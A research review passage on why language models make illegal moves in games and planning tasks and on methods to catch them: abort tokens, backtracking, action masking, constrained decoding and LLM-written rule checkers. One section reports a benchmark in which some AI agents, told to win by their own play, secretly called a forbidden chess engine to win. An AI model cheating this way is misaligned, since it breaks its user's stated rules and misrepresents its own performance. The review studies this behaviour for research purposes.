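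### Ludo and the exact roll

In Ludo, players race four pieces around a board, and a piece needs an exact roll of the die to finish. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) uses 480 positions written by hand, 40 in each of 12 categories. The prompt gives the position, the roll and the rules, but not the legal moves, and the model has to name the piece to move.

The share of illegal answers from the six models, all older ones, was below 1% for DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 4% for Qwen-Plus, 8% for Llama 4 Scout, 10% for Gemma 3 12B and 39% for Qwen2.5-7B. These figures exclude one category that tests reactions to a grudge.

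These rates aren't comparable with those for chess, because the model chooses among only four pieces. A random choice is legal at least a quarter of the time whenever any move is possible, and more often after a six, which allows a new piece onto the board. Qwen2.5-7B made no illegal choices in the three categories where the roll was a six, but 50% to 68% of its choices were illegal in seven of the other eight. Jain and Kumar suggest that weaker models find decisions after a six simpler. A likelier reason is that almost any choice is legal after a six, so the model may hardly be applying the rules.

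Qwen-Plus's failures were much more concentrated. It gave illegal answers in 43% of "overshoot" positions, where the roll would carry a piece past the finish. It failed in 3% of positions in one other category and never in the remaining nine. Each category had 40 positions, so about 17 of its 18 illegal answers came from overshoots.

### Legal now, illegal three moves later

A model that is given the current board may still lose track of the position when it plans ahead. Chai, Peng and Xiong (2026), in *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 119 Chinese chess endgames. In the main setting, the models received an updated board and a list of legal moves before every turn. They could also test a sequence of moves on a copy of the board, writing the moves for both sides.

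An illegal move ended 32.3% of these 6,749 test sequences. A single move was legal 96.3% of the time, but only 47.6% of sequences with three or four moves and 37.4% of those with five to eight were legal throughout. If each move had the same 96.3% chance of being legal, about 86% of four-move sequences would be legal throughout.

Legality probably drops because the list covers only the first move, so the model has to work out each later position itself. The models also chose how many moves to test, which could explain some of the drop. GPT-5.5, which rarely proposed illegal lines, tested only one move in 72% of its sequences, while Mistral Large 3 tested nearly four on average and often proposed illegal lines. Still, a legality rate measured one move at a time can overstate how well a language model follows the rules in a longer plan.

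In a second setting, Chai and colleagues showed the board only once and withheld all later updates. The share of games that ended because of invalid or missing moves rose from 2.7% to 27.6%. However, the prompt for this setting also wrongly described the standard opening position, although the board shown below it was an endgame.

When the prompt supplied the wrong position, the rules program rejected 3,304 first moves. Of these, 70.5% would have been legal in the standard opening, so most followed the rules of Chinese chess but for the wrong board. In the main setting, only 2.6% of the rejected first moves would have been legal in the standard opening. The taxi model made the same kind of error when it confused two intersections, although in that case the error did not come from the prompt.

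With a corrected prompt, the strongest models performed well without updates. On endgames it had solved before, GPT-5.5 won 39.7% of its attempts when it had updates, the list and the test board, and 38.1% when it had none of them.

### Recognising an impossible position

A planner that tracks the board incorrectly could sometimes detect its error by recognising that the resulting position can't exist. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models recognise such positions in chess by asking six models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to evaluate 500 illegal positions. The models' rejection rates ranged from 44.2% to 96.0%.

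A model with a high rejection rate may be rejecting anything unusual rather than showing that it understands the rules. Hu and colleagues also rotated legal positions without pawns by 180 degrees, which leaves them legal, and the models often declared these illegal too. Someone relying on a model to detect impossible positions would need to know how often it rejects legal positions as well as illegal ones, since frequent false alarms would interrupt sound plans.

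This test covers positions rather than the steps between them, so a model could reject every impossible position and still propose an illegal shortcut from a legal position.

### Toward the goal or scattered

Most of these studies can't show whether a model took an illegal shortcut, because they record only how often moves were illegal. This applies to the chess leaderboard, *LLM CHESS*, the card game and both studies of very small models. They count an illegal bishop move that would have given checkmate the same as one that would have achieved nothing.

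Researchers could test whether a model's illegal moves are shortcuts to a goal by comparing them with the other illegal moves it could have made. In chess, for example, they could measure what share of the model's illegal moves would have captured a piece or given check, and compare it with the share among all illegal moves in the same positions. Only a higher share among the model's moves would suggest that the goal influenced its choice.

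Qwen-Plus's errors in Ludo may be illegal shortcuts. If it chose the piece that was nearly home, it was trying to finish with a roll that the rules don't allow. But Jain and Kumar don't report which piece it chose, and it could also have misunderstood the exact-roll rule or miscounted the squares. The pattern isn't general either, since DeepSeek-Chat and Claude 3.5 Haiku made no errors on overshoots, and Qwen2.5-7B's 55% on them was typical of its results whenever the roll wasn't a six.

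In Chinese chess, by contrast, the rejected first moves mostly fit the wrong starting position, so the goal isn't needed to explain them. This finding covers only the setting with the faulty prompt, and the study doesn't classify the illegal moves in the test sequences by whether they would have helped.

Graphs allow a clearer test, because the distance to the goal can be measured by counting edges. In 2023, Momennejad and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4, using a set of tests called CogEval. The models had to find routes through small graphs described in words, such as rooms joined by doors. They sometimes invented edges or went round in loops. Only invented edges that lead nearer the goal would count as shortcuts.

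The path-star results of Xu and colleagues provide more direct evidence for newer models. On longer arms, nearly all of Qwen2.5-7B's errors were jumps ahead along the correct arm, toward the goal. However, the model had been trained on this one task and had to answer without writing out its reasoning. An unfinished search could also explain these errors, so they don't prove that the model gave the goal more weight than the missing edge.

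### Breaking the rules on purpose

An agent may also cheat while making only legal moves, for example by editing the game's files or getting forbidden help. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to win a game of chess or Go by their own play, but left the address of a game engine where they could find it. Calling the engine counted as cheating. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro never called it, GPT-6 Astra called it in 25% of games, and Grok 4.7 called it in all of them. This ranking has little to do with how well the models follow the rules of chess. On the leaderboard, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first attempt was illegal on 12% of its moves even at its highest reasoning setting, though it played only three games. GPT-6 Astra's first attempt was illegal on 0.5% of its moves. Cheating also depends heavily on what the agent thinks the user wants. In a separate chess test, the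 original prompt said the aim was to measure whether the agent could beat the best chess programs. When Phan and colleagues changed that sentence to refer to other players, GPT-6 Astra's cheating rate fell from 90% to 15%, and Claude Fable 5.1's from 30% to zero, in 20 games each. Stating more clearly what is allowed can therefore prevent much of the cheating, but it won't prevent illegal moves by a model that is wrong about where the pieces are.

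## Detecting and blocking illegal moves during generation

An illegal move does little harm if something catches it before anyone acts on the plan. The model itself can learn to flag the move, or a separate program can check each move and block the illegal ones.

### Training a model to flag its own mistakes

Feng and colleagues added a second kind of training sequence to the path-finding task of *ALPINE*. It contains the beginning of a correct path, one illegal step and an abort token. In the example graph, it could be "Start Goal Start A D" followed by the abort token. The loss applies only to that token, so the model learns to stop after the jump from A to D without learning to make the jump. To build the sequence, the researchers only have to check that no edge leads from A to D.

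Flagging a step requires a different calculation from planning one, because the legality of the last step depends on the previous node and the current one. The simplest way to combine the two is to add a score for each, as in next-step planning. Suppose the model gives the last step a score of *f*(previous node) + *g*(current node) and flags it when the score falls below a threshold. In the example graph, A → C and B → D are legal, while A → D and B → C are not. But

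[*f*(A) + *g*(C)] + [*f*(B) + *g*(D)] = [*f*(A) + *g*(D)] + [*f*(B) + *g*(C)]

because both sides add up the same four numbers. If both legal steps score above the threshold, their total is more than twice the threshold, so at least one of the illegal steps must also score above it. Reversing the rule, so that high scores mark illegal steps, doesn't help. The same problem arises in any graph that has two such edges but lacks the crossed pairs.

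A single transformer layer can still solve the problem, because its feed-forward network isn't limited to adding. In the construction by Feng and colleagues, one attention head retrieves the target's row of the reachability table, and a second retrieves the previous node's row of the adjacency table. The residual connection carries the current node. For each node *v*, one feed-forward unit computes

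max(0, [*v* is the current node] + Adj(previous node, *v*) − 1)

where the square bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. The result is 1 only if *v* is the current node and the previous node has an edge to it. After a legal step exactly one unit is active, and after an illegal step none is.

The abort token starts with a score of 3*c*, where *c* is a large constant. After a legal step, an active unit subtracts 6*c* from that score. Other units score the next nodes in the usual way, so a legal and useful node gets 2*c*. The abort token therefore scores highest after an illegal step but not after a legal one.

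This detector needs one unit per node. Feng and colleagues prove that, for some graphs, a network with one hidden layer can't use far fewer. For *n* nodes, the number of units must grow at least in proportion to *n*/log² *n*. The proof counts the graphs whose nodes have a fixed order and whose edges run only forward. There are 2^(*n*(*n*−1)/2) of them, and each requires a different set of answers from the detector. A network with *r* units has at most about 4*rn* parameters, which limits how many different sets of answers it can give. The bound is for the worst case, so a regular map such as a street grid might need fewer units.

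Trained one-layer models also rely on the previous node. In 300-node graphs, the larger models gave the abort token a probability of 0.99 after an illegal step to a node that could still reach the target. Blocking attention to the previous node cut that probability to 0.008. Replacing the previous node with one that had an edge to the current node cut it to 0.001.

The models also learned to abort at many dead ends, which the construction doesn't do. After a legal step to a node that couldn't reach the target, the average probability of aborting was 0.72. Correct paths never pass through such nodes, so in the training data they appeared only immediately before an abort token.

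### What retrying gains

When the model emits the abort token, a small program discards the attempt and starts again from the original prompt. It allows up to 100 attempts per problem, or 10 on Blocksworld. The program also rejects graph paths that don't end at the target and Countdown solutions whose last line doesn't give the target number. The comparison models use the same program but have no abort training. All the models sample their moves.

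The table shows how often the returned answers had each fault. The last column gives the average number of attempts per problem after abort training.

| Task | Fault | Ordinary training | Abort training | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs, larger models | illegal step | 2.4% | 0.4% | 1.03–1.09 |
| Mazes | crosses a wall | 22.5% | 13.7% | 1.70 |
| Countdown, three numbers | no valid solution | 59% | 51% | 3.7 |
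| Blocksworld, 8 or 9 blocks | illegal move | 26.7% | 5.9% | 1.10 |

The smaller graph models improved only from 5.4% to 3.6%. Abort training can also make a small model worse when retries aren't allowed. Without retries on 500-node graphs, it lowered the share of valid paths by about 11 percentage points for models with an embedding size of 120, and by less than 3 points for those with an embedding size of 384. The construction would need 1,000 feed-forward units for planning and detection on a graph of this size. The small models had 480 and the larger ones 1,536, so a shortage of units may partly explain the small models' larger drop, although the embedding sizes differed too.

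In mazes, abort training cut wall crossings on a single attempt to 9.4%. The rate in the returned answers was higher, at 13.7%, because each retry replaces an aborted attempt with a new one that may cross a wall without the model flagging it.

On Countdown, the share of valid solutions rose by 8.2 percentage points, but 51% of problems still failed. About half of these failures came from arithmetic mistakes, and nearly half came from using a number that wasn't available. The error sequences in the training data contained only arithmetic mistakes, so the model had no examples of using unavailable numbers. Training with four error sequences for each correct one increased the gain to 11.6 points.

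In the Blocksworld experiment, which used the pretrained language model Qwen3-0.6B, most of the improvement came from longer training. Abort training involved nine times as many updates as ordinary training, and a model that received the same number of updates on correct plans alone returned illegal moves in 8.9% of cases. On a 300-node graph, however, doubling the ordinary model's training made it slightly worse.

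### Starting again or stepping back

A restart also throws away the correct steps before the mistake. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) proposed Self-Backtracking, which removes only the last step and continues from there. The model learns to emit a backtrack token after a mistake, and the training loss covers both that token and the correct steps before the mistake. The mistakes in their training data included wrong arithmetic, the use of unavailable numbers, and legal steps that didn't lead to the target.

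On Countdown problems with four numbers, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters solved 28.6% after ordinary training and 73.5% with Self-Backtracking. Little of this gain came from backtracking itself, since the model trained with Self-Backtracking solved 70.7% with 32 samples and no backtracking. With greedy decoding, it solved only 28.9%. The method helped mainly because the program could draw many solutions, drop those the model had flagged, and pick the most probable of the rest.

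Feng and colleagues compared the two methods on their three-number version, using the same small model and the same error sequences. With about 470 output tokens per problem, the model solved 43.1% of problems after ordinary training, 49.3% after Self-Backtracking training and 51.5% after abort training. When they swapped the procedures, the abort-trained model solved 51.6% by stepping back instead of restarting, and the Self-Backtracking model solved 49.3% by restarting.

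The loss therefore seems to explain the small difference, and the choice between restarting and stepping back hardly mattered. But these problems take only two equations, so a restart wastes little work. Stepping back should save more on long plans.

### Illegal moves in the hidden state

Illegal moves may be detectable from a model's hidden state even if the model never trained on any. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied an Othello model trained only on random legal games. They measured how far its hidden state shifted at each move and compared the shifts before and after a suspected violation. An illegal move scored higher than a legal one 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rose to 75% when they first used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the hidden state into simpler features.

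The score is too weak for a practical alarm, because illegal moves are rare and most warnings would be false. It also uses the three moves after the suspected one, so it can't flag that move in time to block it.

### Masking illegal moves

An outside program that knows the rules can prevent illegal moves altogether. Masking sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum. Suppose a planner at A gives some probability to three nodes:

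| Next node | Legal? | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | yes | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| E | yes, but a dead end | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| D | no | 0.30 | 0 |

A correct mask prevents a model from making illegal moves, whatever the model has learned. But in this example it also raises the chance of entering the dead end at E, where there are no legal moves, from 20% to 29%.

The program has to track the true position to compute the mask. The model's own estimate of that position may still be wrong. In that case, a mask would limit a taxi model to legal turns, but the model would choose among them as if it were in a different part of the city.

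If the legal moves have a low total probability before masking, the draft may already have gone wrong. In *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) give the example of a model that may not use words longer than five letters. Once it has written "The Fed says the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", every allowed continuation is improbable. Their method runs several drafts at once and tends to drop those where the total probability of the legal moves is low.

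Masking is also common during reinforcement learning. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) proved that policy gradient remains correct for the masked model. The researchers tested masking in a simple strategy game where workers collect resources. Agents with a mask solved the task on every map, from 4×4 to 24×24 squares, while agents penalized for invalid actions solved it only on the smallest. However, the masked agents came to depend on the mask. When the researchers removed it after training, the average score fell from 40 to 34 on the smallest map and to 17 on the largest.

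*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) explains part of why training without a mask causes trouble. Making an action less likely in states where it is invalid also makes it less likely in similar states that the agent hasn't reached yet. For example, an agent in a corridor can learn not to use "descend" before it ever finds the stairs. Zabounidis and colleagues kept the mask during training but also taught the model to predict which actions are valid. Their agents scored 43.2 when these predictions replaced the true mask, compared with 43.9 when they used the true mask.

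### Legal at every step

The usual form of masking for text is constrained decoding. In *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023), a parser reads the output so far and returns the tokens that the grammar allows next. The method needs the model's token probabilities, which may not be available if a company offers its model only as a service.

Such checkers can apply a stricter test than whether the next step is legal. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) describes one that blocks a token if no continuation could make the output valid. In the example graph, this test would block E as well as D when the target is Goal. An output can still fail if it reaches its length limit too soon. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) gives the example of text that stops before the model has closed its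 brackets.

The stricter test can take a lot of computation. Suppose a delivery driver has to visit each customer within a set time window. Going first to a customer with a late window may be allowed, but it can make the driver miss the other customers' windows. *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems* (2026) points out that ruling out all such choices is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case.

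### How a mask changes the mix of plans

A mask can also change how often a planner chooses each legal plan. Suppose one goes from Start to A or B with equal probability. From A, it moves to C with probability 0.9 and jumps illegally to D with probability 0.1. From B, it moves to D with probability 0.3 and jumps illegally to C with probability 0.7. After C or D, it always goes to Goal.

| Path | Model's probability | Share of its legal paths | Share with a mask |
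|---|---|---|---|
| Start, A, C, Goal | 0.45 | 75% | 50% |
| Start, B, D, Goal | 0.15 | 25% | 50% |

The mask corrects the second step but can't change the first, so the model takes the route through B twice as often as it does in the plans that are legal without masking. Both routes reach the goal here, so this does no harm. But if illegal moves are a sign that the model is in an unfamiliar situation, masking keeps it in that situation.

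The effect can be much larger. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes strings of five binary digits in which a first digit of 0 allows only 00000, while a first digit of 1 allows any ending. A model that assigns all strings equal probability should produce each of the 17 valid strings with probability 1/17. With a mask, it produces 00000 half the time.

Rejection sampling avoids this distortion by discarding the whole plan and starting again after every illegal step. If the planner detects every illegal step, the surviving plans have the shares in the third column. A perfect abort token with restarts would give the same shares. The number of attempts grows quickly with plan length. If 1.5% of steps are illegal and errors are independent, a 50-step plan takes about two attempts on average and a 200-step plan about 20.

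Özgü and colleagues instead trained a small model to estimate, for each allowed token, how likely the output is to end up valid, and multiplied the masked probabilities by this estimate. The resulting distribution was, on average, four to five times closer in KL divergence to the correct one than with masking alone, and generation took at most 25% longer. Another option, described in *GrammarRL* (2026), is to keep the mask on during reinforcement learning and reward the finished output, so the model learns which allowed tokens lead to good results.

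### A checker written by a language model

All these masks need a program that encodes the rules. *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, to write one. The paper reports that illegal moves caused 78% of the same model's losses in a chess competition on the website Kaggle.

The code has one function that proposes a move and another that checks whether a move is legal. The code plays test games until it makes an illegal move or crashes, and the language model then uses the error messages to revise it. A search program keeps several versions of the code and favours those that make the most legal moves. This process took 14.5 rounds on average, but 64 for chess. In later play, Gemini-2.5-Flash proposes each move, and if the code rejects it, the model gets a warning and tries again.

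Lou and colleagues did this for 145 text games, after removing lists of legal moves from some of the prompts. In new test runs, the code made only legal moves in every game. They then played 32 of the games in full, 16 with two players and 16 with one. In the two-player games, Gemini-2.5-Flash with its checker won 56.3% of matches against the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro and lost 38.2%. In the one-player games, Flash with the checker had an average reward of 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro and 0.673 for Flash alone.

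In another version, the code chose every move without a language model. It scored 0.870 on the one-player games, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.844 with high reasoning. GPT-5.2 played each game only five times, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

According to the paper's abstract, the checkers prevented all illegal moves, but in its results for full play, some got through in 7 of the 16 one-player games. In the fifteen puzzle, where the player slides numbered tiles into order, 3.4% of moves were illegal with the checker and 15.3% without it. These errors probably didn't show up in the test runs because the code proposed the moves there, and a language model makes different mistakes. The score also doesn't measure how often the code rejects legal moves, so a checker that allowed only one legal move in each position would have a perfect score.

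### What each method needs

| Method | Needed beforehand | Needed during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Abort or backtrack token | correct plans and labelled errors | a way to restart or undo steps |
| Mask | a program that knows the rules | the true position at every step |
| Predicted mask | the true mask during training | the model's own predictions |
| AutoHarness | an environment that reports illegal moves | the generated code and the current position |

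Masking is the obvious choice when a fast program can check whether a step follows the rules. This was true of every task on which Feng and colleagues tested abort training, so a mask could have blocked all the illegal steps that their models missed. Abort training would be more useful where nobody can write down the rules but there are records of which steps failed, such as a log of commands that a computer system rejected. Abort training also requires that the model can finish a draft before anyone carries it out, because a taxi that has already taken several turns, for example, can't go back to the start of its ride.
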